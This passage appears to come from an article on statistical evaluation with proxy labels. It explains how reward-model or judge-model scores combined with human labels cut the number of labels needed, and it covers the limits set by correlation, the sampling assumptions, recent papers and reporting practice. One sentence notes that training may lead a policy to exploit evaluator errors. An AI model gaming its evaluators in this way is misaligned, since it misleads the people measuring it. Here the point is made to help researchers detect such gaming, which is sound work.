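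That is only slightly better than the 1.8 points from human labels alone. About 28 more human labels would have given the same improvement as the 10,000 proxy scores. The improvement is small because the correlation between the human and proxy verdicts is only 0.26. With unlimited proxy scores, the best weight reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision by a share equal to the squared correlation. The reduction is 7% at a correlation of 0.26, 25% at 0.5, 49% at 0.7 and 81% at 0.9. The comparison of two methods that needed 10,000 human judgments to detect a 51% preference would still need about 9,300 with a proxy this weak.

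The agreement rate is a poor guide to how many labels the method saves. The reward model in the example agrees with people on 75% of the sample. A rule that always favoured the chosen response would agree with them on 85%, but it would save no labels because its output never varies. The method allows any numerical prediction, and using the size of the reward model's margin instead of just its sign may raise the correlation.

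The human-labelled pairs must come from the same population as the unlabelled pairs. If annotators label only pairs that the reward model has flagged, or skip difficult ones, the measured error will not apply to the rest of the dataset. The reward model must not have trained on the 400 human labels, since it would then reproduce them better than it predicts new ones. Even a valid correction estimates only what these annotators would choose under these instructions.

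Researchers have since applied the method to language models used as judges and measuring tools. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (both 2026) cover judge models. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) develops a weighted version for measurements of text, because the original method is not guaranteed to be more precise than human data alone. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) addresses the case where earlier votes influence which language models people compare next. Most earlier versions assume this does not happen. According to the paper, its confidence statements remain valid even if the assumed preference model, such as Bradley–Terry, is wrong.

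### What a study should report

A study should name the model used for each job: labelling the pairs, selecting them, guiding the training, choosing the settings and judging the result. It should also describe what is known about each model's training data, including any labels that came from another of these models. Readers can then see where the evaluation is circular and where the models are likely to share errors.

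Results tables should show the training proxy's scores in a separate column from held-out evaluators' scores, and any overall average should exclude the proxy's scores. Every evaluator should also score the untrained model at the same settings. If a judge model compares answers, the table should list its wins, ties and losses separately. With several evaluators, their disagreement rate on the trained policy's answers is more useful than their agreement on an old benchmark, because training may have led the policy to exploit errors that do not appear in the benchmark.

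Any claim about what people prefer needs human labels on a random sample of the pairs left after filtering, for a filtered dataset, or of the new answers, for a trained policy. The study should publish the four counts in a table like the one above, the number of judgments per pair and the instructions to annotators. From the counts, readers can calculate the human result, the proxy's bias and the correlation between proxy and human labels. If the study also gives a corrected estimate, it should state the weight λ and report the estimate's standard error next to the standard error from the human labels alone, so that readers can see how much the proxy contributed.
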